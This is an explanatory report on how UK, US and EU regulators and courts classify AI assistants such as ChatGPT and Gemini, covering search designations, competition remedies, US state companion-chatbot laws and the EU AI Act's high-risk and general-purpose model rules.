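The legal basis for reaching Gemini is the provision on bundled products, which the CMA could also use against Microsoft if it designates that company. In Google's case, the "users" are publishers and the other product is Google's AI.

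The regulator gave Google six months, until 3 December 2026, to introduce the main controls and nine months to introduce the page-by-page ones. The rule lasts until the designation ends in October 2030, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* (2026).

Publishers doubted that they could use the controls in practice, because AI Overviews are so prominent that a site that opts out may lose visitors to one that stays in. Several also asked for separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said that the two were becoming a single experience, and the CMA decided that more choices might make the controls too complicated. The CMA promised to watch whether publishers get better terms and to consider further measures if they don't.

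ICLE raised a different problem with regulating only one company. Google would need publishers' effective consent to ground its AI in their content, while other AI developers would answer only to general copyright law. Google also complained that it might face heavier restrictions than its close rivals. The CMA replied that its rule deals with Google's power in search and leaves copyright to the government. That is a fair answer about the rule's purpose, but the rule doesn't cover ChatGPT's use of publishers' work.

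### Has the CMA reopened the question?

Gemini's status does not seem to have changed, and the CMA has not announced the consultation it promised to hold before changing it. But the CMA has begun to treat other assistants as search services. On 23 September 2026 the CMA (2026) proposed that Google show users of Android phones and Chrome a screen for choosing their search service, and that AI assistants be allowed to appear on it. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that people were increasingly using assistants as their search service.

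An assistant would have to meet general search, technical and security criteria. Google argues that assistants fall outside the activity the CMA designated, and that including them could push rival search engines off the screen, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). OpenAI supports the proposal but objects to Google deciding which of its competitors qualify. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, worries about how the screen would be filled. If more than twelve services qualify, five would get places by popularity, which the CMA would at first measure by app downloads. People download ChatGPT for many reasons besides search, so counting downloads would favour it.

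DuckDuckGo's complaint raises the same measurement problem that the CMA had with queries. A general-purpose product looks larger on a measure that counts all its uses than on one meant to isolate search.

The proposal is consistent with Gemini's exclusion, because the CMA can order Google to offer people alternatives to its search engine without deciding that each one belongs to the activity in which Google has power. Still, if ChatGPT passes a general search test for the choice screen, the CMA will find it harder to explain why Gemini isn't providing general search when people use it in the same way. In early November, the CMA was still analysing replies and expected to decide by the end of the year, Wraight reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026).

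### The American order went further than the American market

In the United States the government had to define a market because it was suing Google for breaking the law. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search services and in the text adverts that appear beside search results. Google had argued for a wider market that included every place people go for answers, such as Amazon for shopping. Mehta rejected that definition because a general search engine answers questions on every subject.

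By the time he chose remedies in September 2025, AI had become a central issue. He wrote that generative AI products "may yet prove to be game changers" but were not close to replacing traditional search engines. The CMA noted that its own conclusions were consistent with this.

His order nevertheless covers Gemini. Google had protected its search engine partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. Evidence at the remedies trial showed that Google was also paying Samsung an "enormous sum of money" every month to preinstall Gemini, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK announces proposed measures in Google investigation*. Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can still pay for a place on a phone, as long as the phone maker remains free to carry rivals. His final judgment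 also limits default deals to one year.

The order can also benefit AI companies, because Google has to share some of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine with qualified competitors, and companies that make assistants can apply. The order restricts how Google distributes Gemini and may help OpenAI improve ChatGPT, even though both products are outside the market that Mehta defined.

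As with browsers in the Microsoft case, the court could act on a product outside the market because it might later threaten the monopoly. If a court had to wait until the new product became a substitute, it could act only after the threat had succeeded or disappeared.

Mehta and the CMA held similar views of how AI related to search, but their rules reached Gemini in different ways. Mehta restricted Google's distribution deals but refused to order choice screens or new ways for publishers to keep their content out of Google's AI. The CMA ordered the publisher controls and has proposed the choice screens. Google could not have predicted which rules it would face just from knowing that Gemini was outside Mehta's market or the CMA's activity.

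Such orders are limited because each rule must be connected to Google's power in search. The CMA could stop Google from favouring Gemini in its search results, but it couldn't use this designation to make Gemini safer.

The American restrictions also depend on the finding that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. The appeals go to the DC Circuit, which decided the Microsoft browser case. If the court overturned the finding, the limits on Gemini would end too, because no court has found that Google has a monopoly in AI assistants.

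## ChatGPT as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act

While the CMA was keeping Gemini out of its definition of search, the European Commission was moving towards treating ChatGPT as a search engine. It officially did so on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how online services deal with illegal content and other harms. The CMA had to decide how far Google's power in search extends, whereas the Commission had to fit a chatbot into a list of services that legislators had settled before ChatGPT existed.

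### A chatbot meets a list

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. The Act covers intermediary services, which carry or store information that other people provide. The three types are conduits (such as internet providers), caching services that keep temporary copies, and hosting services. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads its users' content to the public.

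Search engines have a definition of their own, but the Act doesn't make clear which of the three kinds they belong to. A service is an online search engine if it:

- lets people search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in a particular language
- accepts a query on any subject, whether typed, spoken or in some other form
- returns results, in any format, that lead to information related to the request

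The first version of ChatGPT did not fit the DSA's definition of a search engine because it answered only from what the model had learned in training and could not look anything up. In October 2024 OpenAI launched a search feature, and ChatGPT now automatically searches the web when a prompt needs it and writes an answer with links.

The Digital Services Act's definition of a search engine covers results "in any format", which helps to bring in ChatGPT's web search because a written answer can count as results. The definition also refers to searches of "in principle" all websites. This wording helps too, because some websites block OpenAI's crawlers, but no search engine covers everything. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, note that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions. They also cite a recital of the 2024 AI Act, which says that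 a chatbot may be a search engine if it searches the web and works the results into its answer. A recital guides interpretation but is not itself a rule.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it doesn't search, because the model's parameters store knowledge from much of the web and serve the same need as a search engine. This seems a stretch. An online encyclopaedia also answers queries on almost any subject with information its writers found elsewhere, but it doesn't let anyone search all websites.

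### 159.1 million people who search

The DSA's strictest duties apply to search engines and platforms that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A search engine's users are people who submit a query and see information that the service has indexed and presented. Services must publish their user numbers every six months.

OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to 30 September 2025. For the six months to 31 March 2026 the figure was 159.1 million, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026). That is almost a third higher, and three and a half times the threshold. Roblox, a gaming service that the Commission designated as a platform on the same day, was just above the threshold, with 46.6 million.

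These figures count people, so they are a poor measure of how much of ChatGPT's use is search. Suppose each prompt has a 5% chance of triggering a web search. Someone who sends 20 prompts a month then has a 64% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.95^20), and someone who sends 100 is almost certain to. A service can therefore have very many search users even if it searches the web for only a small share of prompts.

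Estimates of that minority vary widely. Lorente and Gardhouse cite 46% of prompts, while the CMA's data showed 5% to 10% in June 2025. The CMA's figure is probably more reliable for that date because it came from the companies, but the share was rising quickly.

Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, not only those who set off a search, because users don't control when it searches. The choice makes no difference for ChatGPT. It would matter for an assistant with 60 million users in the EU, only 30 million of whom set off a search in a typical month, because the DSA's threshold for a very large search engine is 45 million.

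OpenAI had in effect accepted the search engine category before the Commission acted. Its transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024, and it didn't contest the Commission's description, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026).

### Why not a platform?

The European Commission announced that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". The Commission classed Reddit and Roblox as platforms because they let users publish content to the public.

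ChatGPT mostly doesn't make users' content public. A conversation is private unless the user shares a link to it, and the model writes the answers. Custom GPTs are a partial exception, because paying users can build these versions of ChatGPT and publish them for other users to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this makes ChatGPT a "hybrid" of a platform and a search engine, whereas the Commission uses "hybrid" for a chatbot that also searches. Even if they are right about custom GPTs, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them, so the Commission would have had trouble showing that this part of ChatGPT reaches 45 million users.

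The label may also affect who is liable for what ChatGPT writes. Under the DSA's safe harbour, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal material that a user has stored on it, provided that it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that the model's output is someone else's content, which OpenAI might have welcomed. If ChatGPT then invented a criminal record for a local councillor, OpenAI could compare itself to a social network on which a user had posted the lie.

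This is a good reason for caution, but the label alone would not have protected OpenAI. The safe harbour covers information that a user provides, and a court would still have to decide who provided the invented record. In a 2011 case about eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its protection if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its sellers' offers. A company that writes the text itself is much further from neutral. Lorente and Gardhouse, who want ChatGPT to count partly as a platform, accept that the model's output isn't hosted content.

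Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't rule out safe harbour protection either. During the negotiations over the DSA, national governments wanted to give search engines the same safe harbour as caching services. The final text doesn't mention a safe harbour for search engines, and lawyers still disagree about whether they have any.

### Two prompts about an election

The harder problem is how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but may not apply if the person then discusses with it whom to vote for.

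ChatGPT easily fits the DSA's definition of a search engine when a voter asks it for a list of candidates, because it sends a query to the web, reads some pages and returns names with links. If she instead discusses her vote and explains that she cares about rents and buses, ChatGPT might reply without searching, using its training and what she has told it. Yet this is the conversation in which a wrong or slanted answer could change her vote.

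ChatGPT may run a search for either prompt or for neither, so the boundary between them is less clear than the example suggests. On the narrow reading, the designation covers only answers that involve retrieval, while on the wider reading the chat function is a "related system" that OpenAI must include when it assesses the risks of its search engine.

| Request | What ChatGPT does | Narrow reading | Wider reading |
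|---|---|---|---|
| Who is standing? | Searches the web | Covered | Covered |
| Who is standing? | Answers from training | Not covered | Part of the risk assessment |
| Whom should I vote for? | Searches for manifestos | Probably covered | Covered |
| Whom should I vote for? | Answers from the conversation | Not covered | Part of the risk assessment |

The second row is awkward for the narrow reading, which leaves out a list of candidates from training even though such a list is more likely to be out of date than one from the web. The narrow reading would also let OpenAI change how much of ChatGPT the law covers by adjusting how readily the model searches. And if a person asks both questions in one conversation, ChatGPT still has the names it found for the first answer when it writes the second.

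Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue for the wider reading. The DSA requires the largest services to assess risks from the design or functioning of the service and its related systems. They argue that the chat function could be such a system. Even if it isn't, the way OpenAI designs and trains the model affects how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, so an assessment of search has to cover the model as well as the search feature. The Commission has also announced that it will have powers to investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system", but has not said whether that includes ordinary chat.

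Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated because of its social networking features, not its messaging. As far as they can tell, the ChatGPT decision doesn't separate the product's functions either. The comparison shows that the Commission can designate a mixed product under its ordinary name. But designation didn't turn Snapchat's private messages into platform content, and OpenAI could argue that private chat is equally separate from search.

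That argument is weaker for ChatGPT. Snapchat's users write their own messages, and the company can run messaging and public posts as separate features. In ChatGPT, one model writes the search answers and the chat, often in the same conversation, so the wider reading seems better, at least for the risk assessment.

But if everything that shares a model with the search feature is a related system, the search label barely limits what OpenAI would have to assess, which would include ChatGPT's coding help and roleplay. Joan Barata, a legal scholar, raised a version of this worry before the designation. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he said that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that regulators would need to separate tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers. Separating them would be very hard because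 ChatGPT now does both in a single reply.

The Commission may clarify the election examples soon. On 10 November 2026 it opened a consultation on new election guidelines for the largest platforms and search engines, with a focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). Comments closed on 23 November.

### What OpenAI has to do

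The new duties apply from January 2027, four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must:

- assess each year the "systemic risks" of its service, including illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and take steps to reduce them
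- pay for an independent audit every year
- give data to regulators and to researchers whom regulators have vetted
- offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling the user
- publish a searchable archive of its adverts
- report twice a year on how it moderates content

The Commission supervises OpenAI's compliance with the Digital Services Act together with Ireland's media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act separately regulates the model that ChatGPT runs on.

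Some of these duties suit a chatbot well. A risk assessment can cover almost any product, and the listed risks include harm to mental well-being. On the wider reading, OpenAI would have to consider what ChatGPT says to people like the woman who told it about her break-up, whereas on the narrow reading it would have to do so only if ChatGPT searched the web when replying to her.

Some of the Digital Services Act's rules assume a page of ranked links or posts. Olaizola Rosenblat examines one of them, the rule on profiling. When ChatGPT searches, an algorithm chooses which sources to read and cite, but the user sees one written answer, so it is hard to tell what the system put first. She thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations should count as profiling, so OpenAI might comply by letting people switch memory off and use a temporary chat. But a person can reveal her job, health and politics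 within a single conversation, and ChatGPT will use all of it in the next reply. An assistant that ignored what the user had just typed would be useless, so regulators will have to decide when using that information counts as profiling.

The advert archive raises a similar problem. OpenAI began showing adverts in 31 European markets on 24 August, a week before the designation. They appear beneath answers on the free and cheapest plans, and OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products would be relevant. The DSA requires the archive to show whether an advertiser targeted particular groups of users, and how. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints, which would reveal, for example, whether a company can ask to appear beside people discussing their symptoms. She expects OpenAI to resist.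 It could argue that a hint picks out a conversation and not a group of people. That is literally true, but for an advertiser's purposes, people discussing their symptoms are a group.

The duty to give researchers access to data may prove the most useful. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can use only publicly accessible data, which helps them much less with ChatGPT than with Reddit because ChatGPT shows each answer only to the person who asked.

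### The Digital Markets Act has another list

The DSA's companion law, the Digital Markets Act, deals with market power rather than harm. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers, but only for the "core platform services" it lists. Generative AI isn't listed, so the Act could cover ChatGPT only under another category, most plausibly as a search engine or a virtual assistant. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services.

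Respondents to the Commission's first review of the Act disagreed about whether the list needs changing. Many wanted stricter enforcement of the existing rules. Others called for a new category for generative AI, or for a definition of search engine that explicitly includes it. A smaller number, including the gatekeepers, thought it was too early to intervene in a new and competitive field.

The European Commission decided not to revise the Digital Markets Act, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). It separates AI products that are an integral part of a service it has already designated, such as AI Overviews in Google Search, from distinct services, which may need their own designation. The CMA made much the same distinction between AI Mode and Gemini. The Commission plans to assess whether some distinct services are virtual assistants. If none are, it could open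 an investigation into adding a new category.

Whether ChatGPT is a virtual assistant depends on what it does with a request. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* reports that some commentators think chatbots fall outside this definition because their main purpose is to answer directly. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2022, but it becomes less accurate as assistants start to book taxis and order food. The definition also does not require access to other services to be the software's main purpose.

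### Rules that help assistants

The Commission has also used the Act to help AI assistants compete. On 16 July 2026 it adopted two binding decisions on Google, one of them about Android, which about 60% of European smartphone owners use. Google must give rival assistants free access to 11 features that Gemini relies on, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Users will be able to wake their chosen assistant by voice and let it read the screen or carry out tasks in other apps. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of these changes, and a year longer to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

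Five of the features, including control of other apps, are sensitive enough that Google may limit them to assistants that pass a certification scheme. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this for giving Google back discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. Under the Commission's limits on the scheme, independent assessors will take part, Google can't add commercial conditions, and each application must be answered within four weeks.

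The other decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive the data. So the Commission now treats such chatbots as search engines under both Acts, and in this case the classification benefits their providers.

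Apple has faced less pressure over assistants. The Commission's 2025 decisions on the iPhone's operating system were mainly about connected devices such as watches and earbuds. In its April review, the Commission reported only that it was talking to other gatekeepers about default settings and equal access to their operating systems. Neither the Android decision nor those talks require the Commission to decide what kind of service an assistant is, because the duties fall on the operating system.

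### Could ChatGPT become a gatekeeper?

Vermeulen and Lemoine think that a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched" now that the Commission has called ChatGPT a search engine. The wording of the two Acts supports them, since their definitions of a search engine are almost identical. But the Digital Markets Act asks for much more than a large number of users. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if:

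- it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion
- its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- the service has met those user numbers in each of the last three financial years

OpenAI is worth far more than €75 billion, and its search feature has many users. But it launched the feature in October 2024, so it can't meet the condition of three full years of such figures before the end of 2027. OpenAI could also dispute the number of business users, because ChatGPT relies partly on outside search providers. For a search engine, business users are businesses with websites in its index.

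The Commission can designate a company without the presumption, after an investigation, if the service is an important gateway between businesses and customers and its position is secure or soon will be. It opened such investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025. In February 2026 the Commission declined to designate Apple's advertising service, even though it met the numerical thresholds, because it wasn't an important gateway.

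The evidence that ChatGPT is a gateway to news websites is mixed. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it sent people to these sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million in the same months of 2024. That is a large increase, but still very few visits for a service with hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT may keep readers instead of sending them on, which would worry publishers but would not make it much of a gateway to their sites.

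OpenAI's obligations would also depend on the category. If ChatGPT were classed as a virtual assistant, it would face rules about how it treats the outside services people reach through it. If it were classed as a search engine, it would have to rank websites fairly and share search data with competitors, including the smaller ones that, like OpenAI, will apply for Google's data in January.

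## Companion chatbot laws and other rules tied to a use

The Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT because ChatGPT is one of the kinds of service the Act lists. Other laws cover an AI system because of a particular use, such as keeping someone company or sorting job applications. This can make a rule target the harm it is meant to prevent much more directly. But legislators then have to decide whether coverage depends on what a system's maker intends it for, what people actually use it for, or what it can do.

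American states have tried all of these approaches in regulating companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted twelve states with such laws by September 2026 (*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

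### What counts as a companion

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations are ways of meeting those needs. The law excludes:

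- bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm
- stand-alone smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier conversations or preferences to keep the user engaged, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The law excludes customer service systems, companies' internal tools, and anything "primarily designed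 and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

California's law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so a chatbot can qualify even if its maker never meant it to be a companion. New York's law defines one by its design, and a company's marketing can take a product out of scope. Actual use matters mainly in California's exclusion for business bots.

California's law clearly covers a dedicated companion app. Coverage is slightly less certain in New York, because the app must do all three things in the law's definition. A romantic character that never asks an unprompted question about feelings might fall outside the law, even if a user spends months confiding in it.

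A general assistant probably falls under California's law because it can chat warmly and remember what people tell it, and its maker can't easily claim that people use it "only" for productivity. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also concludes that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion. The best counterargument is that an assistant with its memory switched off sustains no relationship, which a company could argue because the statute never defines "social needs" or "relationship". New York's older law probably doesn't cover the assistant, because the maker can point to marketing about work and deny having designed it to simulate a relationship.

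The California and New York laws both ordinarily exclude a shop's customer service bot. But many shops now build these bots on general-purpose models, and a lonely customer may talk to one about things unrelated to an order. Read literally, California's exclusion would then no longer apply, because the customer has used the bot for something other than customer service. A court would more likely consider what the shop uses the bot for, which is how New York's exclusion is worded.

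### New York's second law

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much broader law to protect minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not the system simulates a relationship or meets a social need. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that this can reach general-purpose assistants, and it is hard to see how ChatGPT or Gemini could fall outside it.

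The exclusions are also narrower. A bot for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", so how it is marketed no longer matters.

| Product | California, 2025 law | New York, 2025 law | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered if it has all three features | Covered |
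| General assistant | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Shop's help bot | Excluded if the shop uses it only for customer service | Excluded | Excluded only if it can't answer other questions |

The new law bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for any user the company hasn't confirmed is an adult. These include promoting self-harm, claiming to have feelings, flattering the user, and using personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. An assistant therefore couldn't bring up the woman's break-up the next day unless the company had confirmed she was an adult. A shop's bot that could also discuss football might break the law by telling a customer that a coat would look wonderful on her. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

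The shop can instruct its bot to refuse other subjects, but the law doesn't specify how reliably it must refuse. A bot that answers one persistent customer in a thousand on another subject isn't strictly "unable" to respond. The attorney general could settle the point by making rules under the law.

There is a good case for covering general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. A law limited to dedicated companion apps would not cover these conversations.

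One objection to New York's definition is that it also covers coding assistants and research tools that few people would ever confide in. This matters less for a company whose product has none of the twelve features, because it doesn't have to check anyone's age. But flattery is one of those features, language models often produce it, and no developer can promise that its model never will. In practice, most companies may have to check ages or give every adult a version meant for children.

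### Other states and Washington

California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators to either work out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*.

Tobey and colleagues found that most of the twelve laws cover only bots with human-like features that sustain a relationship. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Connecticut also forbids offering a companion bot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, which leaves a company little room to rely on what it intended.

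The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it defined a companion by how it is designed, as New York's older law does. The Federal Trade Commission took a broader view in September 2025, when it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and demanded information from OpenAI and Alphabet as well as Character.AI.

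### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems largely by use, though it has separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

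The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but few of the technical standards that companies need were ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market generally get a grace period until their design changes significantly, which may happen soon for an assistant that its maker updates every few months.

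A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, while a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The Act treats foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose.

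Rules tied to a use suit software sold to rank job applicants, because the provider can test it for bias against women or older applicants and explain its limits to employers. But a recruiter can also paste forty CVs into a general assistant and ask for the best five.

### Who answers for the forty CVs?

The European Commission addressed this problem in its May 2026 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which don't bind the courts. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

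| How the provider presents its assistant | Is the assistant high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for any kind of work, with no exclusions | Yes | The company that made it |
| The terms exclude hiring, but the adverts show it ranking applicants | Yes | The company that made it |
| All the materials clearly exclude hiring | Only once an employer adopts it for hiring | The employer |

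The recruiter can't avoid the rules by making the final choice herself. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification under the draft. The Act exempts systems that do some minor tasks, but never systems that profile people, and ranking applicants almost certainly involves profiling.

The last row of the table follows from the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk. The employer would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy and data quality. The original maker stops being the provider of that system.

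The maker must normally help the employer by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A consistent disclaimer therefore keeps the maker's assistant out of the high-risk category and also frees the maker from helping an employer who ignores the disclaimer. That employer must then take responsibility for a model it knows almost nothing about. A careful employer would buy proper recruitment software instead, which may be what the legislators wanted, but applicants would have little way of finding out if a careless employer carried on using the assistant.

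It is also unclear when using a system differently counts as changing its purpose. An employer that adopts an assistant to screen applicants for every vacancy has surely changed its purpose, but a single manager who tries this once may not have. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and AI agents can be harder to identify.

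### Foreseeable use and actual use

The same 2026 amendments deal with disclaimers better. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a provider if the system is intended for that purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the rule only if they use the system to generate such material.

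The maker of a general image generator can't avoid this rule through its terms of service, but it can comply by building effective safeguards, without removing the underlying capability. The rule doesn't affect people who use the same generator to make birthday cards.

A duty can also depend on what happens in a conversation. California's companion law requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. The law may cover millions of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets, but operators need to make the referral only when someone mentions harming themselves. This makes a wide scope much less burdensome, although operators have to monitor conversations closely enough to notice these mentions.

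Several laws can cover one product even when duties attach to its use. In Colorado, from 2027, limits on bots claiming to be lawyers could apply while the woman's assistant drafts her sublet contract, and the companion rules could apply when she turns to her break-up. At least eight other state laws deal only with mental health bots. Europe has reduced the number of supervisors but not the number of rules. The amended AI Act makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of systems that form part of a search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT falls into both groups.

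Foreseeability is of limited use for limiting a law's scope over general assistants, because almost every use of them is foreseeable. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about hiring, medicines and heartbreak. A duty to prevent every foreseeable harm would come close to regulating everything the model can do. The ban on sexual images avoids this problem because legislators named the harm precisely.

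Naming harms in advance leaves gaps, though. Annex III doesn't list companionship as a use, and the Commission can add new uses only within the eight existing areas, none of which covers companionship. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts, discussed AI companions in November 2026 as one possible subject for its future work.

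## The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model

When rules depend on how AI is used, an employer who ranks job applicants with a general assistant can become responsible for a model another company made. The EU AI Act therefore also puts duties on the companies that make general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are later used.

### Why the model has its own rules

Recital 97 of the Act describes models as essential components of AI systems. A model becomes a system only when other components, such as a user interface, are added. The same model can be used in a chatbot, a bank's help desk and a translation app, each from a different seller. If the law regulated only finished products, every seller would have to explain how the model was trained and where it tends to fail, which only the model's maker knows. The European Commission gives much the same reason for the duties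 on model makers, saying that companies that build on a model have to understand it to meet their own obligations.

Timing is another reason. A developer copies newspaper articles into its training data long before a shop builds a help bot on the finished model, so a copyright rule aimed at the shop would apply too late to prevent the copying.

The Act has a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a product that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. ChatGPT is one, so OpenAI has duties for the underlying models as well as any that apply to the chatbot. The European Commission's help desk for the Act explains that AI agents have no category of their own, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system.

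### The definition, phrase by phrase

An AI model falls under Article 3(63) if it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and shows "significant generality". It is hard to imagine a model that meets only one of these conditions, and the Commission treats them as a single test. The definition sets no numerical threshold for either. Lawyers could argue about how many tasks make a wide range, or whether translating French and translating German are distinct tasks.

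The word "capable" is the most important part of the definition. A model sold and used only for summarising insurance claims is still a general-purpose model if it can also write code and plan a holiday. A disclaimer can keep an assistant out of the high-risk category, but it doesn't affect whether a model is general-purpose. The word "competently" narrows the definition by excluding weak models that write fluent nonsense about everything.

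The definition also mentions models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting a hidden part of its data, such as the next word of a sentence, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The word "including" introduces this phrase, so such training is an example, not a condition. Recital 97 lists other training methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

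A model can meet the definition however the developer puts it on the market, whether by offering it for download, letting customers' software send it requests over the internet, or building it into the developer's own app. Other companies must be able to integrate the model "into a variety of downstream systems or applications", but nobody has to have done so yet. This condition probably excludes few models, because almost any software can use a model that takes in text and returns text.

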